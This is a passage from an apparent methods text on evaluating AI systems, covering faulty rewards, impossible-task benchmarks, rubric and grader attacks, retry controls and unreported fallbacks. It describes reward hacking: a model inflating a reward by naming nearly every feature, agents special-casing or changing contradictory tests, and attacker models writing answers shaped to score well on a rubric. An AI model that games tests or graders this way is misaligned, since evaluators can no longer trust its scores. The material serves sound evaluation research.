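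The team then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on faulty versions of this reward while recording the true one. One faulty version checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, which a model can satisfy by naming nearly all of them. In one run with this version, the number of features the model named rose from about 6 to 7.5, and the faulty reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Two runs trained on the true reward ended with an average true reward of 0.871.

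Other faults had different effects. A reward for the correct decision alone reached its maximum almost immediately, so 137 of the 150 training steps provided no learning signal. Random errors in reading the explanation weakened learning. A reward that left out one of the rules gave wrong scores but mostly ranked explanations correctly, and did no clear harm.

Arunkumar and colleagues found that they could summarise the damage in one formula:

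damage ≈ β × s × u

Damage is how much lower the final true reward is after training on the faulty reward than after training on the true one. The selection error *s* is the chance that the faulty reward scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counted as half. An evaluator can measure *s* before training by scoring explanations of known quality. The factor *u* is the share of training steps in which competing answers get different rewards. The model learns nothing from the other steps. The slope β was 1.81 for optimistic rewards, which score explanations too high on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones.

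For example, if *s* is 0.2 and *u* is 0.6, the formula predicts damage of about 0.22 for an optimistic reward and 0.09 for a pessimistic one. An optimistic reward often gives credit for some easy bad habit, which training then reinforces. A pessimistic one tends not to credit good work, which wastes training but doesn't teach the model a bad habit.

The formula is less exact than it looks. The team fitted it to 13 runs after seeing their results. When they repeated the experiments with different software, optimistic rewards again did more damage per unit of selection error, but the slopes were only 0.565 and 0.175. Damage from the reward that could be satisfied by naming everything fell from 0.218 to between 0.017 and 0.096, and none of the team's explanations accounted for the drop. Evaluators can use the selection error and its direction as a warning, but can't use these slopes to predict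 how much damage will occur elsewhere.

Zhang's weak tests also gave scores that were too high, yet they did little measurable harm. One likely reason is that naming every feature raises the score on every question, so training can easily make that one behavior more common. The wrong programs shared no such behavior. In the largest persistent group of false passes, the 55 programs with confirmed bugs were all different.

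### Tasks that no honest system can pass

A task that asks for the median of a list becomes impossible if the description stays the same but one test expects 3.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. A correct function returns 2.5 and fails. To pass, a system has to treat that list as a special case, change the test or otherwise depart from the description. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in existing programming benchmarks so that they contradict the written task, and counts every pass as a violation of the description.

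The expected score without exploitation is zero, so the result is easy to interpret. In tau-bench's impossible requests, by contrast, refusing is the right answer and even an agent that does nothing can pass. But the instructions must specify whether the description or the tests take priority. Otherwise, a pass could reflect a programmer's reasonable assumption that the description is out of date, rather than an attempt to exploit the grader.

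An agent that special-cases an impossible test may solve the possible version properly, so the pass rate on impossible tests can overstate how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks. The same limitation applies to the unsolvable cases used to detect leaks.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to written answers. Each task has a few documents and a question that they can't settle, so an honest answer has to admit that. A language model writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A second model, the attacker, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score well. A third model scores that answer and a prepared honest one. The attack succeeds if the attacker's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and an independent check, called the oracle, finds that the attacker's answer makes a claim the evidence doesn't support.

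One task required an exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents contained no trials on preventing infection and no such probability. The rubric gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. An answer that said 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Across 150 tasks, attacks succeeded against 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. On 45 tasks selected for difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. When the rubrics were based directly on the benchmark's list of permitted and forbidden claims, none of the 45 attacks succeeded. This result overstates the rubrics' resistance to attack because the oracle used the same list. Even if the trials were independent, zero successes in 45 would leave an upper bound of 6.4% on the success rate.

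The choice of oracle, the model that checks the answers, changed the results more than most differences between models did. Qin and colleagues tried three oracles on the same 45 rubrics written by Claude Opus 5, with the attacks and scores already fixed.

| Who has to find a violation | Successful attacks out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 |
| All three models | 15 |
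| At least two | 28 |
| Any of them | 36 |

The same answers therefore give a success rate of 33% or 80%, depending on how the evaluator combines the verdicts. None of the rules is known to be right. All three models read the same list of forbidden claims, so an error in the list could make all of them wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected three of the honest answers, which the team then found did break the written requirements. An evaluator should choose the oracle and the rule for combining verdicts before the run, and have people check a sample of the disagreements.

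The benchmark also has 48 questions that can be answered from the evidence, to catch rubrics that reward any refusal. Rubrics from three Claude models put the correct answer first in all 144 cases. But a crude rubric that rewards decisive answers and penalises hedging also made no errors on the 36 questions that resembled the impossible ones, even though attacks had succeeded against it on 64% of the hard impossible tasks. Passing this control therefore shows little more than that a rubric doesn't reward refusal indiscriminately.

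An attack that succeeds on demand may still be rare in normal use. In a small test on 18 of the hard tasks, a model that never saw the rubric wrote five answers to each, and the answer that scored highest on the rubric was selected. For 13 tasks, at least one of the five answers was honest, and so was the selected one. For the other five tasks, every answer was dishonest. The rubrics were much weaker against a system that had optimised its answers for them.

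### Pairs with equal real progress

One agent may score higher than another because it did more of the task. Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026), in *PartHackBench*, ruled out this explanation when testing graders that give partial credit for long tasks. Each task has three to five goals, and a separate program checks which ones hold at the end and whether the agent was responsible for them. They compared two runs only if both matched on every goal, so any difference in the grader's score is an error.

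Suppose a task has four goals. An honest agent achieves two and stops. Another achieves all four, then undoes two. Both runs end with two goals met, but a grader that gives credit for the most goals met at any point in the run awards 0.5 to the honest run and 1.0 to the other.

A language model searched for such runs on 18 tasks and found valid pairs for 15. The grader that rewarded the best point a run reached gave the adversarial runs 0.252 more credit on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.154 to 0.351). Ten of the pairs differed by more than 0.10.

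A grader that looked only at the final state necessarily showed no difference, because it scored the same goals that the team had used to match the runs. Two language-model graders gave the adversarial runs only 0.022 and 0.017 more credit on the pairs designed to fool the first grader. When the attacker targeted them directly, the differences rose to 0.069 and 0.048 on the pairs it found. A grader can therefore look almost immune if the evaluator tests it only with attacks designed for another grader.

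A grader can give equal scores to every pair that should score equally and still fail to measure partial progress, for example if it gives full credit for finished tasks and zero for everything else. Yang and colleagues therefore added a positive control in which an agent undoes some of its work, which should lower the score. The grader based on the best point reached missed all 14 cases, while the two language-model graders caught 10 and 12. The tasks are simple and artificial, and the team asked a model to find the attacks, so the figures don't show how often ordinary agents earn credit through such attacks.

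### Editing one part of a run

An evaluator can often make a pair of runs to compare by changing one detail of a recorded run, without rerunning the agent. In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this to test rewards for agents that search for documents and cite them. They kept the question and answer the same and either removed all the searches, replaced a citation with one that doesn't exist, or replaced it with a real document that the agent had never retrieved. Each edit makes the run worse, so the reward should fall. They counted an edit as a successful attack if the reward stayed the same or rose.

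A reward for correct answers alone failed all three tests, because none of them changed the answer. A reward that also scored the quality and origin of the citations caught every removed search and invented citation on 593 questions, which gives an upper bound of 0.50% on its failure rate for these two tests. But swapping in a real document that hadn't been retrieved succeeded in 4.30% of cases, and in 6.66% when the attacker could choose the best of eight documents. A larger penalty for citing unretrieved documents reduced both rates to zero.

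Adding several other penalties made the reward worse. The best of eight swaps then succeeded in 3.37% of cases, because an edit could trigger one penalty while removing another. In one case, the edited run scored 0.39 less than the original under the single larger penalty. Under the full set, the original also lost 0.8 for citing a document outside the benchmark's list of supporting evidence. The edit removed that citation, so the edited run scored 0.41 more than the original. An evaluator who repairs a reward should therefore rerun all the pairs after each change, even if the change only adds a penalty.

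Liu and colleagues then trained one model with the original reward and one with the larger penalty. The model trained with the larger penalty cited more accurately on average, by 2.02 points, but was no less likely to cite documents it hadn't retrieved. It had little opportunity to learn to avoid this, since the relevant check had flagged only 18 of 58,368 attempts during training. Each reward was used in only one training run, so some of the 2.02 points could be ordinary variation between runs.

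## Controls for repeated attempts

Even with a perfect grader, a score can be misleading if the system can retry after each failure. A system with a 40% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 78% chance of solving it at least once in three independent attempts. If a report gives only the 78%, or compares it with another system's single-attempt result, retries have inflated the score by 38 points.

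Three measures keep these results apart. *pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@1 = *p*, pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, pass^k = *p*ᵏ

When a benchmark counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, the average score depends on how a system's chances of success are spread across tasks. Two invented systems could both have a pass@1 of 40%, one with a 40% chance on every task and the other with an 80% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest.

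| Measure | 40% on every task | 80% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 40% | 40% |
| pass@3 | 78.4% | 49.6% |
| pass^3 | 6.4% | 25.6% |

Extra attempts nearly double the score of the system with evenly spread successes but add less than ten points for the other, because they don't help on tasks it can't solve. An evaluator therefore can't calculate pass@3 from an average pass@1 and needs the results for each task.

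### Estimating the measures from logs

Suppose a system makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them pass. The unbiased estimate of pass@k is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain at least one pass. For example, if two of eight attempts pass, there are 56 ways to choose three attempts, and 20 of them include no pass. The estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 20/56, or 64.3%.

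Putting the observed rate of 2/8 into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ gives only 57.8%. This shortcut is too low on average, because underestimating *p* lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. The matching estimate for pass^k is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the share of groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt passes.

Both estimates require the system to make all *n* attempts whatever the results. Many harnesses stop at the first pass, so they log more attempts on hard tasks than on easy ones. For the invented system that can solve only half the tasks, such a harness would log an average of 1.24 attempts on each solvable task and three on each impossible one. Dividing passes by attempts would then give 23%, although pass@1 is 40%. The share of tasks that pass on the first attempt would still give the correct figure.

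### Stopping at the first pass

A harness that stops at the first passing attempt also uses the grader to select which answer counts. Outside the benchmark, someone who gets three different answers from a system still has to work out which one is right. On four-option questions, a guesser that never repeats a rejected option will answer every question correctly within four attempts.

Some systems have their own checker, such as tests supplied with a programming task, and can retry without using the benchmark's grader. However, the checker will sometimes accept wrong answers. Suppose 30% of a system's attempts are correct, and its checker accepts all of these and 10% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 37% of attempts, and 0.30 / 0.37, or about 81%, of the accepted answers are correct.

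Extra attempts widen the gap between apparent and true success, as in the earlier example with up to 20 programs per task. But if every task is equally hard, the share of accepted answers that are correct stays at 81%.

The share of accepted answers that are correct falls with repeated attempts when tasks differ in difficulty, because retries concentrate on the tasks that the system can't solve, where every accepted answer is wrong. If the system has a 60% chance of solving each task in one half of the benchmark and no chance on the rest, the share after the first attempt is the same 81%. After five attempts, the system has a wrong accepted answer on 41% of the impossible tasks, and the share falls to 66%.

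### Four controls

A score from repeated attempts has several possible explanations, and each needs its own control.

| Control | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Score only the first attempt, using the same logs | The system needed several attempts to reach its score |
| Give the comparison system equally many attempts | The system leads only because it had more attempts |
| Blind retry: start again from the original prompt, with no information about the failure | Another attempt would have helped as much without feedback |
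| Placebo feedback: replace the feedback with generic text in the same format | Any text in that format would have helped as much |

Blind retry and placebo feedback are negative controls for the claim that a system learns from its failures, because neither gives it anything specific to learn from. Some improvement is still expected under either control, since another attempt can succeed by luck. The evaluator has to measure that improvement and check whether real feedback produces more.

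Scoring the first attempt from the same logs requires no extra runs and avoids the noise between separate runs. However, a system allowed several attempts may use the first one to explore. The evaluator has to run the system with a limit of one attempt to measure how well it does with only one.

Systems given the same number of attempts can still differ in cost, because feedback makes prompts longer. Evaluators should report cost alongside the number of attempts, especially if one system makes many more model calls per attempt.

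### Simple retries as a baseline

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) introduced simple retry baselines for coding agents in *AI Agents That Matter*. At the time, developers of several elaborate agents claimed high scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. These agents ran their code on the example tests in the task description and, after a failure, debugged it, reflected on the error or explored other solutions. Repeated sampling was not new, but the team knew of no paper that had compared such an agent with plain retries on HumanEval.

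The retry baseline called the same model up to five times until its code passed the example tests. A variant called warming also raised the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, from 0 to 0.5 over the attempts. A third baseline, escalation, switched to more expensive models after a failure, which makes it a fallback. Across five runs of each agent, warming and the best elaborate agent did not differ significantly in accuracy. Among the elaborate agents, Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more.

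Kapoor and colleagues concluded that it was still an open question whether debugging and reflection help with code generation, and allowed that these methods might help on tasks harder than HumanEval's. Their retry baseline was fair in an important respect, because it relied on tests that any user with the task description would have.

### Blind and placebo retries in self-repair

A stricter test needs both blind retries and a placebo. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) used both to study self-repair, in which a model sees its failed program and tries to fix it. The study tested three small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) on two sets of Python tasks. It covered 290 cases, each pairing a task with a model whose eight earlier programs had all failed the public tests. The model then got four new attempts at each case under each of five conditions. A case counted as solved if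 at least one program passed both the public tests and a set of hidden ones.

| Condition | What the model saw besides the task | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | Nothing | 26 |
| Code plus facts | Its failed program and up to six failed tests | 26 |
| Facts only | Up to six failed tests | 15 |
| Code plus placebo | Its failed program and equally many generic reminders | 11 |
| Bare code | Its failed program | 8 |

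A model was less likely to succeed when shown only its failed program (bare code) than when it started again (blind retry). Blind retry solved 25 cases that bare code missed and missed 7 that bare code solved (p = 0.002 after correction for multiple tests). Showing the failed tests along with the program (code plus facts) offset this loss. Code plus facts solved 21 cases that bare code missed and missed 3 that bare code solved (corrected p = 0.0004). Against the placebo, the corresponding counts were 22 and 7 (corrected p = 0.004).

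Feedback, in the form of code plus facts, solved more than twice as many cases as a well-matched placebo but did no better than blind retry. Code plus facts and blind retry each solved 20 cases that the other did not. Without the blind retries, these results would look like a success for feedback. The failed tests helped a model that was looking at its old program, but the model could have done as well without seeing the tests or the program. Feedback has to beat both controls before an evaluator can say it is worth giving.

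The two methods may still differ despite the tie, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.4 to 4.4 percentage points, which is wide when each method solved only 9% of cases. İşcan selected tasks on which the model had already failed eight times, which probably put blind retry at a disadvantage. Blind retry also used shorter prompts, averaging about 400 characters against almost 1,500 for code plus facts.

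The two sets of tests also show how often an imperfect checker can accept a wrong program. Blind retry produced a program that passed the public tests in 42 cases, but one that also passed the hidden tests in only 26 of those. A user who stopped at the first program to pass the public tests would have had a wrong one in at least 16 of the 42 cases.

### What the placebo could not separate

The bare-code prompt also included an instruction saying that the solution had failed and asking for a corrected, different one. To test whether this instruction caused the damage, İşcan ran a sixth condition with the instruction but no code. It solved 23 cases, close to the 26 for blind retry, and beat bare code by 19 cases to 4. The instruction therefore doesn't explain most of the difference. The code itself or the longer prompt could explain it, and separating the two would require a condition with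 irrelevant code-like text of the same length.

The placebo matched the real feedback in layout and number of bullet points, and the prompts had nearly the same average length, but its generic reminders contained no test inputs or outputs. Some of the advantage of real feedback could come from merely having such numbers and code in the prompt. Feedback with failed tests from an unrelated task would control for this.

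İşcan noticed the advantages over bare code in an earlier run on the same cases, then registered them as hypotheses and generated new programs to test them. The net advantages were again 18 cases each, so they weren't a lucky result of one set of random seeds, though this doesn't show that they extend to other tasks. In a separate sample of 60 cases, both net advantages were only one case, and the placebo beat real feedback by 3 cases to 1. That sample was too small to contradict the main result, but it doesn't support that result either.

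### The audit failures

Both the main run and the sixth condition initially failed their audits. Under the registered plan, any failed automatic check would make the overall verdict "audit failure", even if the statistical tests passed.

In the main run, a check for recycled outputs found that 34 of 7,000 records had the same prompt and output as a record in the earlier run. The seeds were all different, so İşcan concluded that the models had written the same programs again, which is plausible for small models with identical prompts. He then changed the check to count such matches without failing the audit, but a reused seed would still fail it.

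In the follow-up, the checking program reported that 120 results were missing, covering the 60 extra cases under two conditions. The results existed, but the program had looked only in the main sample's folder. İşcan corrected the search and checked that the program still failed if he deleted a result.

Both audits then passed. İşcan changed no outputs or scores and reported the original verdicts beside the amended ones. The repairs seem reasonable, but he chose them after seeing the data, and he had registered the plan only in his own version-control system. An outside evaluator should therefore give the amended verdicts less weight than an audit that passed under its original rules.

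### A promising subgroup that failed to replicate

After the main run, İşcan noticed that feedback seemed to work better when an earlier program had been nearly right. In the 109 cases whose best program had passed at least a third of the public tests, code plus facts solved 10 more cases than blind retry (p = 0.015). He then tested this subgroup with new programs in 69 cases. Feedback solved 6 more cases than blind retry (p = 0.07), but only 1 more than the placebo. Richer feedback, which showed what the program had done on each test, gave almost the same result, solving 3 more cases than blind retry and 1 more than the placebo.

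İşcan takes these results to suggest that the form of the feedback matters more than its content. But the placebo also included the model's earlier program, so the comparison tested only the value of the failed tests. The figures imply that the model solved 5 more cases with the placebo than with blind retry, perhaps because a nearly correct program is a useful starting point.

These follow-ups were not preregistered. They were part of a series of six. One of the six could not run for lack of data, and another used a detector that never triggered on the 24 failed programs it was run on.

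### First, kept and best attempts

A system that retries without access to the grader can be scored on its first attempt, the attempt it chooses to submit, or its best attempt. Only the grader can identify the best attempt, so the third score is what the system would get if it always chose perfectly.

*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures for all three. In the paper's system, a language model writes instructions for a small set of judges before the agent starts work, then acts as both the agent and the judges. If the judges reject the first attempt, the agent gets feedback and tries once more. The second attempt replaces the first only if the judges pass it or score it higher than the first by a fixed margin.

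The table gives average success rates over five runs on the three parts of tau2-bench and on AppWorld, in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. The team used ten labelled tasks from each set to check whether the judges needed adjusting, but changed only the retail judges. The last column is the share of failed attempts that the judges wrongly passed.

| Tasks | First attempt (%) | Submitted attempt (%) | Best attempt (%) | Failures passed by the judges (%) |
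|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 62.5 | 64.0 | 66.0 | 39 |
| Retail | 83.2 | 84.2 | 88.5 | 53 |
| Telecom | 75.0 | 79.6 | 84.2 | 13 |
| AppWorld | 89.3 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 29 |

On the telecom tasks, reporting the best attempts would show a gain of 9.2 points over the first attempts, but the system could achieve only half of that gain by itself. On the retail tasks, where the judges passed more than half of the failed attempts, it achieved less than a fifth. The gap was much larger in a single run with Opus 4.8 on telecom, where the judges scored failed attempts about as high as successful ones and the best attempts scored 18.4 points above the submitted ones.

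Asgari and colleagues also measured the value of the second attempt by rerunning the system without it. The tau2-bench score fell by 14.9 points, far more than the gains in the table. However, each run covered only 18 or 19 tau2-bench tasks, and removing the second attempt could also have changed the lessons that the agent stored for later tasks. The logs give a better measure of the direct benefit of retrying, because the scores with and without the retry share the same first attempt.

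None of the reported ablations replaces the judges' feedback with a blind retry or a placebo. The second attempt clearly helped on some tasks, but the results don't show whether the feedback contributed.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The choice between pass@k and pass^k can reverse a ranking. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on simulated banking work, with eight attempts at each task. The table shows the results for the 25 tasks in which the agent talks to a simulated bank employee who answers questions, approves payments and changes instructions.

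| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) | pass^8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5 | 88 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5 | 76 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0 | 72 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5 | 56 | 20 |

Opus has the highest pass@1, Grok the highest pass@8 and Sol the highest pass^8. The pass@8 ranking is the reverse of the pass^8 ranking. Grok resembles the invented system that has some chance on every task, since it solved 22 of the 25 tasks at least once but none every time. Sol resembles the invented system that is good at some tasks and hopeless at others, since it solved only 14 tasks at least once but five of those every time.

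With so few tasks, the differences in pass@1 are well within the margin of error, and a pass^8 of 20% comes from five tasks. Grok also played the simulated employee for all four models, which might have affected the results. Still, the table shows how much a developer could gain by choosing the measure after seeing the scores.

Consistency also needs to be measured together with success. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents recover after a failure, when they can retry, verify their work or hand over to another agent. It compared separate sets of attempts to see whether the same action did best in each. For one model, the sets agreed 85.4% of the time, but only 1.4% of recoveries succeeded, and every agreement was a tie in which all the actions had failed. pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only consistent success.

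Xu and colleagues also used four attempts to choose the best action and four others to score it. An evaluator choosing between retry strategies should likewise use separate attempts for choosing and scoring. Otherwise, the lucky attempts that led the evaluator to choose a strategy will also inflate its score.

### Retries after infrastructure faults

Some retries are legitimate. If a data centre loses power halfway through a task, the result doesn't measure the performance of the system under test. But the harness needs a strict rule for such cases, so that it doesn't also restart tasks that the system got wrong.

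*ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on faster training for AI agents, gives every training method the same number of attempts on SWE-bench Verified and starts each attempt in a fresh environment. It counts timeouts, invalid code changes and missing test results as failures. These rules may be unfair when the test server is at fault, but they prevent hidden retries.

A slightly more lenient rule allows a restart only if the fault began outside the system and the harness can detect it without using the score.

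| Event | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The machine or the model provider's service fails | Restart the task in a fresh environment, up to a fixed limit, then count a failure |
| The grader crashes | Grade the saved output again without rerunning the system |
| The system runs out of time or sends an invalid command | Count a failure |
| The system's own actions crash the machine | Count a failure |

Xu and colleagues analysed 864 recovery attempts, of which 487 ended because the model did not follow the required procedure and 13 because of a fault in the connecting software. They counted all of these as failures. Under the rule above, the 13 might qualify for a restart, but restarting the 487 would reward the model for its own errors.

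The evaluator should fix the rule before the run, apply it to every system and keep the log of each interrupted attempt. Dropping interrupted tasks from the total is a form of selective reporting, which a later section covers. Reporting a second score that counts every restarted task as a failure also helps. If a system passes 110 of 200 tasks, including four after a restart, the two scores are 55% and 53%, so restarts can explain at most two points of a ten-point lead.

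A random guesser can test whether the harness enforces the attempt limit. On 200 four-option questions with one attempt each, the guesser should get about 50 right. If the harness retries each wrong answer once without reporting it, the guesser should get about 88 right.

### When users can retry too

Developers sometimes argue that repeated attempts are fair because users can also try again. The argument holds if users can recognise a correct answer without the benchmark's grader. For example, a mathematician with a program that checks formal proofs can let a model try a hundred times and keep a proof that passes. For such a user, pass@100 is a better guide than pass@1 if the program checks the right theorem and the attempts are affordable.

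The argument is much weaker for someone who asks for legal advice and can't tell which of three answers is right. That person needs the score of the answer the system finally submits, not the score of its best attempt.

Failed attempts must also be harmless or easy to undo. In one Bank-World task, the agents charged a customer twice for the same fees in 27 of 32 attempts. The benchmark reset the simulated bank each time, so a failure had no effect on the next attempt. In a real bank, the customer would already have lost the money, and another attempt might charge the fees again. The bank needs the work to be right every time, so pass^k is the better measure here.

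A report of a score obtained with retries should give the first-attempt score, the maximum and average number of attempts, and the cost. It should also explain what triggers a retry, what information carries over and how the system chooses its final answer. For the invented system with a 40% chance of solving any task on each attempt, a fair summary would be: "It solved 40% of tasks on the first attempt and 78% within three, with an average of 1.96 attempts. It stopped when a program passed the tests supplied to users, and the comparison system had the same tests and attempt limit."

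## Controls for unreported fallbacks

When a system fails, a harness can pass the task to a fallback instead of retrying the same system. The fallback can be a simpler program, another model, a person, a stored answer, a default value or a random choice. Many products need a fallback, and using one is a fault only if the report does not disclose it.

A fallback can go unreported by accident. If the harness saves only the final answers, the main system gets credit for everything the fallback got right, even if the fallback is a line of code that returns a default answer after a crash. A team may also drop the tasks the fallback handled because the main system never finished them. Those tasks are often harder than average, so the score on the rest is too high.

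There is little evidence on how common either practice is, and no survey appears to have measured it. The published figures come from teams that disclosed their fallbacks. They show how often fallbacks are used and how much they can change a score, but not how often they go unreported.

### Four controls

| Control | Result if the report is sound |
|---|---|
| Log which route produced every answer | The counts for all routes add up to the number of tasks |
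| Run the fallback alone on all tasks | The combined system beats it by more than the margin of error |
| Disable the fallback and count its cases as failures | The score matches what the report credits to the main system |
| Force the fallback to fire | The report lists every forced case and credits none of them to the main system |

The log should record what triggered each switch and which model answered. Some systems switch models in the middle of a task, so the harness has to log each step, and the report should separately count tasks that more than one model worked on.

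Disabling the fallback requires no new run if the main system had already given up on the tasks the fallback handled. But if a router sent those tasks to the fallback before the main system had tried them, the evaluator has to run the main system on them, because it might solve some.

The evaluator can force the fallback to run by making the main system fail on 20 randomly chosen tasks, and can replace the fallback with a dummy that always returns the same unusual string. If the string appears in 26 final answers but the log records only 20 uses of the fallback, six uses went unrecorded.

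### One set of results, four scores

In a hypothetical benchmark of 200 tasks, the main system handles 160 and passes 96. The fallback handles the other 40 and passes 16. The evaluator also runs the fallback alone on all 200 tasks, and the fallback passes 90.

| Method | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the fallback cases | 96 of 160 | 60% |
| Score the combined system | 112 of 200 | 56% |
| Disable the fallback | 96 of 200 | 48% |
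| Run the fallback alone | 90 of 200 | 45% |

A developer could truthfully publish any of the first three figures for the same runs. None of them shows that the fallback alone could have scored 45%, or that the main system therefore adds only 11 points.

If the fallback gives the same answers every time, all 11 points come from the 160 tasks that the main system handled. The fallback would have passed 16 of its usual 40 tasks when run alone, and 74 of the other 160. The main system passed 96 of those 160, which is 22 more. The fallback's pass rate was lower on its usual tasks (40%) than on the others (46%), which suggests that dropping its usual tasks removes harder ones.

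The margin of error depends on how often the main system and the fallback pass the same tasks. Suppose 40 of the 160 tasks pass only with the main system and 18 pass only with the fallback. The paired formula used earlier for sealed runs then gives a 95% interval of 3.7 to 18.3 points for the main system's contribution.

### How often the fallback fires and what it scores alone

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of disclosure. Its system writes agents in which every language model call must satisfy formal rules. If five outputs in a row break the rules, a simple fallback program that provably obeys them takes over. The table gives the fallback's accuracy when run alone, the share of tasks in which it produced the final output, and the system's lead over the best competing method.

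| Benchmark | Fallback alone (%) | Fallback produced the output (%) | Lead (points) | Lead without fallback cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 5.1 | 5.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| DafnyBench | 29.3 | 7.9 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| tau2-bench retail | 5.2 | 15.6 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| tau2-bench airline | 5.4 | 21.6 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 0.0 | 2.1 | 21.3 | 21.3 |

In DafnyBench, an agent adds hints to a program so that software can prove the program correct. The fallback returns the program unchanged, as a do-nothing agent would. It still scores 29.3% because that share of the programs needs no hints, so those tasks don't test the ability to write hints.

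The team may have calculated the last column by dropping the fallback cases or by counting them as failures. On HumanEvalDafny, the percentages fit a test set of 99 tasks, of which the system solved 96 and the best competitor 86. A lead of 8.1 points is eight tasks, as it would be if two of the five fallback cases had passed and the team counted them as failures. The airline figure of 9.7 doesn't fit either method exactly. Publishing the number of tasks and passes for each route would show which method the team used.

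The table makes it unlikely that the fallback explains most of the lead, but it doesn't show the cause. Banerjee and colleagues credit the formal rules, which keep the system from settling on agents that take shortcuts. However, when they stopped telling the model which rule its last output had broken, the HumanEvalDafny score fell from 97.0% to 88.8%, only 1.9 points above the best competitor. Much of the lead on that benchmark may therefore come from retries with feedback.

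A small manual check gives a much rougher estimate of the fallback rate. *ChartAgent* (Srishankar, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that answers questions about charts with tools for measuring bars, slices and lines. If the tools give unusable results, such as a negative bar height or no text for the legend, the agent falls back on its underlying model, GPT-4o. The team read 30 randomly chosen runs on charts without printed values and found a fallback rate below 10%, or at most two runs. If there were two, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would extend to about 22%.

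The published scores suggest that GPT-4o answered more of the questions than this rate implies. ChartAgent sends charts with printed values straight to GPT-4o, so both score 94.33% on those charts in ChartBench, one of the two benchmarks. The overall scores imply that these charts account for about 32% of ChartBench questions, and therefore for nearly 30 points of ChartAgent's overall 71.4%.

Of the 26 types of chart without printed values, 24 have questions that ask for a number. On five of these 24 types, all radar or 3D bar charts, ChartAgent's score is again identical to GPT-4o's. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o answered all the numeric questions on those five types, which would be about 21% of the numeric questions on charts without printed values. The manual check may have counted only the runs in which the agent tried its tools first. A route log would show which questions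 GPT-4o answered.

This doesn't undermine the comparison with GPT-4o itself. ChartAgent can gain a lead only by chance on questions that GPT-4o answers in both cases, so its lead of almost 25 points on charts without printed values must come from the other questions.

### Successes the fallback would have had anyway

In the invented example, a complete route log shows that the main system produced 96 of the 112 passes, or 86%. But the combined system passes only 22 more tasks than the fallback does alone. Readers can't calculate this difference from the log, because it has no fallback results for tasks the fallback never received.

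*CADS* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in simulated searches for genes that a cancer cell line needs to survive. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposes genes to test, and a random draw fills any places it leaves empty. The software then measures the most promising genes again. The team ran the same 20 searches with and without the language model.

| Average per search | With the language model | Without it |
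|---|---|---|
| Places filled by the model | 58 | 0 |
| Places filled at random | 202 | 260 |
| Discoveries from the model's genes | 2.15 | 0 |
| Discoveries from random genes | 0.80 | 2.60 |
| All discoveries | 2.95 | 2.60 |

Counting by origin attributes 73% of the discoveries to the model. But the random draw found nearly as many genes without the model, so the model's net contribution was 0.35 discoveries (95% interval −1.05 to 1.75). Alongside the model, the random draw found fewer than the roughly 2.0 discoveries expected from its 202 places, which is a proportional share of 2.60. The two routes may have competed for the same repeat measurements, or the shortfall may be chance.

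Running the searches without the language model also exposed a flaw in a common test of whether a model learns from experimental results. The test hides or shuffles the results and checks whether discoveries fall. Even without the model, discoveries fell from 2.60 to zero, because the rule for choosing repeat measurements also uses the results.

When the prompt listed the genes already tested, the model filled 176 places and its net contribution rose to 2.90. A repeat with 50 new searches did not reproduce an effect of that size. Using a fixed ranking of genes by their importance in other cell lines produced 12.65 discoveries, far more than any version with the language model. A weak fallback can make the main system look more useful than it is, so evaluators should also compare the main system with the best simple alternative they can find.

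### Checking the route log

A route log can be wrong or incomplete. *CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents checks for cascades, which try a cheap model first and call a larger one only if the first answer looks doubtful. If the larger model is unavailable or calling it would exceed the budget, the cascade returns the last answer it has, and the log records why. The checks compare the order of calls, the costs and the answers with stored records.

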